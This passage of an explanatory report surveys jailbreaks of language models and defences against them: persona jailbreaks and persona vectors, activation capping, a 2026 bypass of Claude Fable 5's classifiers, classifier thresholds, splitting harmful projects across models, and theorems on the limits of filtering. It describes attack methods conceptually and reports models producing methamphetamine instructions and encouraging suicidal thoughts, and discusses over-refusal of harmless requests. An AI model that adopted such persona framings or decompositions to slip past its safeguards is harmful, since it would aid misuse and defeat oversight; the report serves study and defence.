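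The attack's success depended heavily on the kind of content. Across the three models, it worked 96% of the time for promoting xenophobia and 83% for disinformation, but only 23% for hacking and 10% for malware. A model can write a bigot's speech with little more than the character's voice, but working malware also requires technical content. One GPT-4 answer counted as advice on illegal activities even though it recommended blackmail and manipulation only in general terms.

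However, the low rates for technical crimes did not guarantee safety. After a person spent 10 to 30 minutes adjusting the prompts and continuing the conversation, GPT-4 gave detailed instructions for making methamphetamine.

### Traits as directions

Later research looked for characters inside the model. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues found that traits such as evil and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) correspond to directions in this space. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain how to find one:

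1. Write instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both.
3. Use a second model to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the internal activity at one layer over each set of remaining answers, and subtract the second average from the first.

The difference is the persona vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activity while it writes makes the trait stronger.

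Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a similar method to map whole characters in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions as each of 275 characters, with five different instructions per character. Lu and colleagues averaged the activity for each character and looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical figures, such as bards and ghosts, to roles like consultant and reviewer. The ordinary assistant was near the consultant end. The paper defines the assistant axis as the assistant's average activity minus the average over all the characters the models fully played.

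Persona jailbreak prompts from the dataset by Shah and colleagues produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same questions without a persona did so 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Pushing the models' internal activity towards the assistant end of the axis made the jailbreaks much less successful, which shows that position on the axis affects behaviour.

Models also drifted along the axis when nobody was attacking them. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with code or writing kept them close to the assistant end. Emotional conversations and discussions of the model's own nature moved them away, and in one case Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations in much longer coding sessions and also found drift, though its strength varied widely between models. The drift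 mostly affected their tone and how they described themselves.

### Does a good character bring its opposite closer?

According to a well-known argument from 2023, training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. This is called the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's mean-spirited rival in Nintendo's games.

Part of the argument is that specifying a polite, honest character takes a lot of information, because politeness and honesty are complicated, but reversing those traits once a model has them takes little more. Persona vectors give this some support, since a trait and its opposite lie along one line. But a reply titled *thoughts on the waluigi effect* objects that if a trait is simple and the training text already contains its opposite, training for the trait shouldn't make the opposite any easier to elicit.

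The timing supports the objection. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved during its training. They could extract persona vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining, long before assistant training began, and the early "evil" vector still worked on the finished model. The first stage of training after pretraining appeared to increase the vector's effect, though they think this increase was probably an artefact of the measurement. Training on preferences then reduced the effect.

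The Waluigi argument also relies on a pattern in stories, which often introduce a rule because somebody will break it. A model told never to do something may therefore predict that it will do it. The insecure code experiment shows that a little training can change many traits at once, but it used training on bad behaviour, while the Waluigi argument is about training on good behaviour. Mentioning a bad trait also doesn't necessarily spread it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that prompts asking for a trait during training can suppress it later.

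Finally, a long conversation doesn't have to end with the villain. The argument is that the change only goes one way, since a villain can behave politely for a while but a polite character would never behave like a villain, so a long enough conversation always ends with the villain. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the character is a disguised villain, who misbehaves in one reply out of ten. The chance of ever seeing misbehaviour then can't exceed 10%, however long the conversation lasts. Each polite reply also lowers the probability that the character is a villain, to about 1.3% after 20 of them.

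The argument works better for a model that can use only the last 20 replies. The villain's probability then never falls below 1.3%, so the model is certain to misbehave eventually, though at first it would do so only about once in 750 replies.

Even then, models can recover. In one test by Lu and colleagues, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading. After the user asked some ordinary practical questions, its activity returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. *ContextEcho* found that a single reminder largely restored the assistant's usual manner.

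*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats a model as a combination of several personas and proposes a formal mechanism by which good training could make bad behaviour likelier. Measurements would have to show that this rebound actually happens. The theorem by Wolf and colleagues about long prompts requires only that the bad behaviour remain possible, not that good training made it likelier. The evidence so far supports this weaker claim. Models can still play villainous personas after training, but training a good assistant does not generally seem to make those personas easier to elicit.

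### Holding a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, called activation capping. At selected layers, it replaces the activity *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the assistant axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activity lies towards the assistant end. If this is at least *τ*, the formula changes nothing. If it is lower, the formula adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to *τ*. They set *τ* at about the assistant's average value, and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

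Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is a partial patch for one technique. A 60% reduction in the success rates above would still let about 26% to 35% of the attacks through. Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings using the same tests, so the results might be somewhat worse on new ones. They also did not try attackers who adapt to the cap.

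None of the four ability tests involved fiction or role play, where a loss of ability would be most likely. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end. Distance is also only a rough sign of danger. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant end, so a cap on distance restricts both, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still accepted the role, but it either suggested ethical alternatives or refused. This is encouraging, though it is a single example.

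### Portraying a criminal and helping one

A novelist can write a convincing poisoner without giving the reader a usable recipe. The scene needs the character's motives and manner, and perhaps a few technical words. If a model can learn to write such scenes without supplying the substance, dose and source that a real poisoner would need, its weakness to persona jailbreaks resembles a fixable flaw, at least for crimes that require technical help.

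Models have only partly learned this, and they sometimes refuse the portrayal itself. In an example from the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), a user asked GPT-5 to play two supervillains planning to take over the United States. GPT-5 instead offered villains who wanted to conquer the "United Snacks of Americrunch". This was a false positive, because nobody could use a comic-book plot to seize a country.

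In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI models play 800 fictional characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. Another model graded the performances, deducting points for behaviour that was out of character. Average scores were 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good people, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Claude Opus 4.1 came 16th out of 18 model configurations at playing villains, despite ranking near the top for general conversation. With step-by-step reasoning turned on, it wrote a battle of wits between two scheming rulers as a shouting match.

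Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' weaker portrayals of villains. But they compared different models rather than the same model before and after safety training, so villains may just be harder to write. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 as a villain, which shows that better portrayals are possible, but the test did not measure whether it also gave more help with real crimes. Lu and colleagues measured harmful answers but did not grade the quality of the portrayal. Scoring the same answers for both portrayal quality and harmfulness would show much more directly how well models can play a character without giving harmful answers.

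Attackers exploit the opposite mistake, in which a model treats real help as fiction. *Evaluating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) found that its most effective attacks hid a harmful request inside an innocent-looking scenario, such as a scene in which a thief explains a method. A model may treat this as describing a crime rather than teaching one. But accurate instructions work just as well when a character gives them, so safeguards have to be based on what a reader could do with the text.

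That approach fails when the text itself is harmful. If a character in a novel writes a convincing scam email, someone can copy it and send it. A fictional propagandist's speech can persuade real voters. Some of the highest success rates that Shah and colleagues measured were for content of this kind. No model can write the full email for a novelist and withhold it from a scammer if their requests look the same, so this part of the weakness comes with the ability to write persuasively. A company can still limit how many such emails one account produces, which would barely affect a novelist.

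## Harmful and harmless requests that need the same skill

A problem like the one with scam emails arises in computer security, where it affects far more users because programmers ask AI models every day to find and fix flaws in their code.

A defender and an attacker both read the code, look for places where it relies on something it shouldn't, and test whether the flaw is real. Then the defender rewrites the faulty lines, while the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. A model that only did the defender's part would still help attackers, because comparing the old code with the corrected version shows where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes build exploits after seeing a patch. So a model could refuse to write exploits, but no training could make it repair unknown flaws for everyone without giving attackers any help.

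Chemistry has the same problem, according to *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of tests for national security risks. Refusing everyone would mostly hurt people who mean no harm. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) point out in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and they count refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

### Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

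Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Claude Mythos 5, which went only to selected organisations, was the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities into a competing model. When a classifier triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

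The safeguards had done well in testing. In a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, outside researchers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Another tester sent harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

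Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then got past the safeguards with requests that looked like ordinary defensive work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon called administration officials about it on the evening of Thursday, June 11, and at least five other companies also called that evening or the next morning. On Friday the Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone that night.

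Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic's later, fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

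The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his account in detail. In that account, officials imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

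Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the letter did not explain the security concern. A source close to the company said officials had given it 90 minutes to take the models down. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, recounts that Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had used the jailbreak, although the basis for the suspicion was unclear and Anthropic said nobody had raised it in their conversations.

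These accounts are partly compatible. Anthropic did decline to withdraw the model voluntarily, because it thought a narrow jailbreak didn't justify that. It is harder to establish whether Anthropic also refused to work on a fix, and its account of June 30 doesn't address that accusation. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, says more neutrally that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

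Much of the dispute is about how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask. This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers almost nothing new, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the technique is. Sacks was concerned that the bypass opened up the cyber abilities of Mythos, and a method that works on easy flaws might also work on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no such abilities, but did not describe any attempt to use it on harder code.

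The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users had already complained before the ban that the model was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

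### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically scores how likely each request is to be harmful and blocks everything above a threshold. Suppose a company receives a million coding requests, 100 of them harmful, and has to choose between three thresholds. The percentages are invented.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | False positives |
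|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 20 | about 1,000 |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 5 | about 10,000 |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 1 | about 50,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks about 9,000 more harmless ones, or 600 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it from medium to low stops only four more harmful requests and blocks about 10,000 more harmless ones for each. Because harmful requests are so rare, fewer than 1% of the requests blocked at the medium threshold are harmful.

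Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. The margin catches harmful requests that look slightly safer than they are. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier reaches material that was unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June stayed within it or reached only slightly beyond it.

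In July the company published the four categories its cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models can't | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
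| Benign use | Debugging, fixing flaws that someone has already identified | Allow |

A request to fix whatever flaws a program contains doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Fixing the flaws is benign, but finding them may be low-risk or high-risk depending on how well hidden they are, which nobody knows until the model has found them. A classifier that checks the answer has more information, but it still has to determine whether another model could have found the same flaws. The exploit in Amazon's report is easier to classify because writing exploits is on the list of things to block. That makes Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work a little generous, even if any model could write the exploit.

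No threshold can separate identical requests, as with the novelist and the scammer. If 20 of the 100 harmful requests are word for word what a defender would write, a better classifier could improve every row of the invented table and still miss those 20, unless it also blocked every defender who wrote the same thing. (This is a simpler limit than the ones in the formal proofs about filters.)

The missing information is who is asking and whether they have permission to test the system. Anthropic gets some of this information by vetting organisations before giving them access to Mythos 5. That works for a large bank or a software company, but less well for an unpaid volunteer who maintains a small program that many websites rely on.

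Sending blocked requests to another model reduces the harm from false positives. A Fable 5 user loses only the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, so if fewer than 5% of sessions involve a switch, the average loss is less than a twentieth of that difference. But some users lose much more than the average. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, so biologists lost most of what the new model offered, even though users such as novelists lost nothing.

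Some evaluators now measure both kinds of mistake. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when the requests use common jailbreak techniques.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Better engineering can reduce these drawbacks, and Anthropic's earlier research on classifiers shows by how much. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical, biological and similar weapons. An AI model used the list to generate many training examples, including harmless requests on nearby subjects. The researchers then trained one classifier to screen requests and another to read each answer while the chatbot was writing it and stop it partway through if needed.

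People spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype defense without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7% more computing power. In a later public challenge, one participant found a universal jailbreak for the improved version.

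The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), evaluates each answer together with the question. This catches answers that look innocent on their own, for example because the attacker has set up a code word with the model. A lightweight first check uses the model's internal activity to screen all traffic, and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more computing power. This took about a fortieth of the computing power needed to run the second classifier on everything, and it refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over 1,700 hours of attacks revealed one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. An automated attack has since got past deployed classifiers of this kind.

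The first version's drawbacks were therefore largely avoidable, as one would expect from a fixable flaw. But few people have an innocent reason to ask for anything close to instructions for a chemical weapon, while coding is one of the most common uses of AI. The low refusal rates for weapons are therefore a poor guide to what classifiers can achieve in computer security, where many harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones.

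Even there, classifiers can make attacks much more expensive. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four companies' models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300.

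### Harmful projects in harmless parts

An attacker may not need a jailbreak. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies attackers who divide a project between two models, giving the difficult but harmless parts to a strong model with good safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weak model that rarely refuses.

Someone who wants a program with a hidden security hole can ask a strong model for a secure version and have a weak model put the hole in. With Claude 3 Opus as the strong model and Llama 2 70B as the weak one, this worked 43% of the time. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, because Claude refused and Llama wasn't good enough.

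The attacker doesn't have to work out how to divide the project. In another version, the weak model generated harmless tasks related to the harmful goal, sent them to the strong model, and used the solutions as examples in its prompt for the original task. This worked for hacking scripts and for manipulative social media posts. In-context learning helps here too, although the model that learns from the examples isn't the one with the safeguards.

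Each request to the strong model is harmless, and so is each answer. A model could resist only by refusing to write secure code, so this weakness is fully capability-entailed.

How much a model helps an attacker depends on which step is hardest. If that step is plainly harmful, a weak model can't do it and a strong model with good safeguards will refuse. Writing an exploit for a well-protected system may be an example. Finding the flaw is also difficult, but it looks like maintenance, so a strong model may help with it.

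A company can look for suspicious patterns across many requests, even if it can't judge them one at a time. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to detect attacks of this kind. That was a problem for business customers whose data Anthropic had promised not to store. In November 2026 the company began publicly testing a system that flags misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Attackers can respond by opening several accounts or using several companies' models. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the harmful step took place on a model that anyone can download and run privately, where no company would see it.

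### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

The Fable 5 dispute lasted two weeks partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four scores add up to an initial level:

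- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If this is zero, the grading stops at CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different attacks or targets it works for. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
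- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that a trusted researcher keeps secret can score zero.

The company can choose to raise the initial level but cannot lower it. One possible reason for raising it is that the jailbreak "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Under this scale, something like a weakness that comes with ability therefore counts as more serious than a bug with the same immediate effects.

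Capability gain changes with time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then would have given attackers something valuable, but finding it today gains them nothing because every scanner detects it. Comparing a model with available tools is sensible, but it has the odd consequence that if one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models become less serious on this scale.

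Amazon's bypass would apparently have been graded CJS-0 based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same. Government officials might have scored it by what it could unlock in Fable 5 and given it a much higher grade. An agreed scale clarifies the disagreement, but someone still has to decide which evidence counts. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide on their own when to update their safeguards. The scale doesn't solve that problem if the developer also assigns the score.

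The idea has since spread beyond Anthropic's partners on the draft. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks, modelled on the one security engineers use for ordinary software flaws. It grades each jailbreak by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026).

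### What Anthropic patched

Anthropic's new classifier stopped more than 99% of attempts to use one technique as Amazon had described it. Anthropic did not report how well the classifier works against people who adapt the technique to evade it. The company also did not try to stop all requests that reveal flaws in the course of fixing them, because it wants defenders to be able to make such requests.

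The fix also didn't change the model itself. Mythos 5 is the same model, and finding flaws is one of the main things its users want it for. The classifier restricts this ability from outside the model, but it also interrupts people writing ordinary code more often. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase.

The classifier added very little safety for the flaws in Amazon's report, because a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same flaws and write the same exploit. The classifier is useful mainly if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. That possibility worried the government, but Anthropic considered it unproven.

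Blocking the whole class of requests would mean refusing to look for errors in code whenever an error might be a security hole, and few programmers would want such a model. There is also a good argument for accepting some of the risk, because attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once a defender repairs it and users install the repair. Good uses of advice about poisons don't hinder misuse in this way. The argument is strongest when defenders get a capable model before attackers do, as Anthropic tried to arrange by giving Mythos to selected organisations first.

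The abilities of other models limit that head start. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse to a range of models. The best two closed models gave forbidden help less than 1% of the time, while the leading model with downloadable weights gave it 44% of the time. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can therefore often get help from another model, so Fable 5's classifiers matter most for the flaws that weaker models still can't find.

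## Mathematical limits on removing or filtering harmful behaviour

Proving that a weakness comes with an ability requires showing that every possible model with the ability also has the weakness. Several research groups have looked for such arguments and proved theorems that hold under particular assumptions. The theorems' relevance to an actual chatbot depends on how well it fits those assumptions, though they are often cited as proof that nobody can make language models safe.

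### A small harmful component and a long prompt

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two text generators, one badly behaved and one well behaved:

P = *α*·P₋ + (1 − *α*)·P₊.

Here P is the probability the model gives to a whole sequence of sentences, P₋ and P₊ are the sequence's probabilities under the bad and good generators, and *α* is the weight of the bad generator before the model receives any text. Safety training can make *α* tiny.

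The theorem also assumes that the bad generator stays bad. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and the bad generator's average score must be no higher than some negative number *γ* after any prompt. Finally, the two generators have to remain distinguishable. On text that the bad generator writes, the logarithm of P₋/P₊ must grow by more than *β* per sentence on average. Then for any *ε* above zero, there is a prompt of about

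(1/*β*)·(log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences that brings the average score of the whole model below *γ* + *ε*.

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. Once the model has read a prompt, the odds that it continues as the bad generator are

odds after = odds before × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt).

If the prompt is typical of the bad generator's output, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of that generator by at least *e*^*β*, so it dominates after enough sentences.

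Suppose the odds of harmful behaviour start at one to a million and each sentence the attacker writes doubles them. Twenty sentences make the odds even. If the developer then improves the training so that the odds start a thousand times lower, at one to a billion, the attacker needs only ten more sentences.

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds starting at 1 to a million | Odds starting at 1 to a billion |
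|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 1 to 977,000 |
| 20 | about even | 1 to 954 |
| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | about even |

Another defence is to generate 1,000 answers and show the user only the best-behaved one, but the attacker again needs only about ten more sentences to overcome it. Standing instructions to behave well help more, because the prompt needed to overcome them grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good generator, so the attacker has to write enough to outweigh them too.

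Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the two generators from a real model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used it in place of the bad generator. When they prompted the chat model with text from the copy, it became disagreeable within a few sentences. An instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. For Llama models and traits like this one, they estimated that *β* was between 5 and 20, so each sentence multiplied the odds by at least about 150, rather than by two.

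The estimated *β* was five times as large for the chat model as for the version with only pretraining. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with the right prompt. The later measurements of personas give this idea little support.

### When the theorem does not apply

If *α* is exactly zero, the theorem fails, because no amount of evidence can raise odds of zero. Ordinary training doesn't reduce *α* to zero, because a language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, and methods such as RLHF mostly raise or lower the probabilities of outputs without eliminating any. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) calls such training "support-preserving" because every output that was possible before remains possible.

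The researchers also put filters around a range of current models and let the filters make more and more queries before choosing an answer. The share of harmful answers fell at first but levelled off above zero for every model. This is weak evidence of a real lower limit, because the researchers used a list of keywords to identify harmful answers. Such a list can also flag harmless answers, so the measured share might have levelled off above zero even with a perfect filter.

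The theorem requires more than a harmful output remaining possible, though summaries of the result can suggest that this is enough. A model might give a harmful reply 1% of the time, whatever it has read. Every harmful text is still possible, but no prompt can raise the rate above 1%. The chance of *n* harmful replies in a row is 0.01^*n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the model contained a generator with a fixed weight *α* that always misbehaved, that chance could never fall below *α*. So this model has no such component, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

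The theorem therefore concerns models that infer from a prompt what kind of text they are continuing. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) found that in-context learning appears when the training data come from a mixture of simple sources, because the model infers which source it is reading. Real chatbots do something similar, but they don't match the theorem exactly. Anil and colleagues measured power laws, which rise more slowly than odds that multiply with every example. The Llama model that Ackerman and Panickssery retrained mostly stopped responding to additional harmful examples while still learning from harmless ones.

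Developers may therefore gain more by weakening the inference than by reducing *α*. In the example above, halving *β* doubles the attacker's prompt from 20 sentences to 40, while dividing *α* by a thousand lengthens it only to 30. One way to weaken the inference is to mark who wrote each token, as role embeddings do.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a different argument against perfect training, based on analytic functions. These functions are so smooth that their values on one small region determine their values everywhere connected to it. A single set of weights therefore can't exactly follow one such function on harmful inputs and a different one on harmless inputs. But safety doesn't require an exact match, and a smooth function can approximate both as closely as desired if the two kinds of input stay apart. This is hardest where harmful and harmless requests look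 almost the same.

### Filtering by meaning

A company could accept that its model will sometimes write harmful text and try to catch that text before anyone sees it. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about form from rules about meaning. Software can check exactly whether an answer contains a banned word, but a rule against giving instructions for a crime is much harder to enforce.

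Language models can write programs, and whether a program is harmful depends on what it does. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a detector could perfectly identify programs that delete a user's files. For any program Q, one can write a new program that runs Q in isolation and then deletes the files. The new program would delete the files only if Q finishes, so the detector would reveal whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that deciding whether a program finishes is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can do it for every program.

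Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. This follows because a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm. For an undecidable rule, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. The same limits apply when the filter is a language model.

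Real systems limit the length of an answer, so the number of possible answers is finite. In principle, a perfect filter could therefore check each answer against a complete list of forbidden ones. But if the rule for what is forbidden is undecidable, no general method can produce that list for every length limit.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a theorem about answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer with any reversible code the user specifies and that the user can decode it. The disguised version of a forbidden text should also be forbidden, but any harmless text is the disguised version of a forbidden one under some code. A filter with access only to the answer, and no information about which codes the user has, must therefore block everything or nothing.

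The theorem depends on a very broad definition of a forbidden text, which includes even a soup recipe if some contrived code turns it into instructions for a weapon. In that case, the dangerous information has to be in the code itself. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the prompt along with the answer, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, since the prompt may reveal the code.

Even a filter that classifies every answer correctly can fail when the harm comes from combining answers. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, consists of functions that can each be harmless. A user can request these functions in separate conversations, so the filter never checks the complete program. In the most extreme case that Glukhov and colleagues consider, a filter permits only two answers, and a user extracts a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits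 per character, a 2,000-character text would take 16,000 requests.

Assembling the parts also takes knowledge. Someone who can arrange letters into a forbidden text already knows the text, so a model that supplies only letters doesn't help. The method is most useful when the parts are hard to make but easy to combine. Jones and colleagues showed that the method can work in practice when a weak model completes a harmful project with help from a strong one.

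### Filters with less computing power than the model

Companies usually want filters that use much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on what such filters can do. The paper considers a powerful model that its owner doesn't trust and a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. People can train the filter by trying prompts on the model, but the filter can't inspect the model's weights while in use. It also has to let ordinary prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

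The theorem assumes that ordinary prompts vary a great deal and that harmful requests make up a tiny share of all possible requests. It also assumes that the time-lock puzzle Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996 is secure. The puzzle is quick to create but takes a long series of steps to solve, and extra processors don't make solving it faster. Cryptographers believe it has no shortcut, but nobody has proved this.

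Let *t* be the time the model needs to produce a token. The theorem states that there is a constant *ε* between 0 and 1 such that, for any model M and any source of ordinary prompts, there are a modified model M′ and a source of harmful prompts with these properties:

- M′ behaves like M on almost all ordinary prompts.
- The harmful prompts make M′ behave as M would if it received the harmful request openly.
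- No filter whose running time grows more slowly than *t*^*ε* can distinguish the harmful prompts from ordinary ones with more than a small advantage over guessing.

The proof uses a puzzle to hide the harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, while the filter does not.

There is no reason to expect an honestly trained chatbot to contain the mechanism that M′ uses to find and solve these puzzles. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out that the theorem doesn't make such a chatbot vulnerable. Ball and colleagues therefore show that a specially built model has the weakness, but not that the weakness is capability-entailed. Their result is most relevant to a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. Even if the model behaves well in ordinary use, a prompt filter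 that uses little compute can't guarantee that the model is safe.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model may seem contrived, but they warn that contrived weaknesses sometimes lead to real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed to be of only theoretical interest. This is a reason to take the theorem seriously, though one example is weak evidence of how often such attacks occur.

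The theorem also covers only filters whose computing power becomes an ever smaller share of the model's as models grow. It doesn't cover a filter that always uses a fixed share, such as the quarter or so that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers needed.

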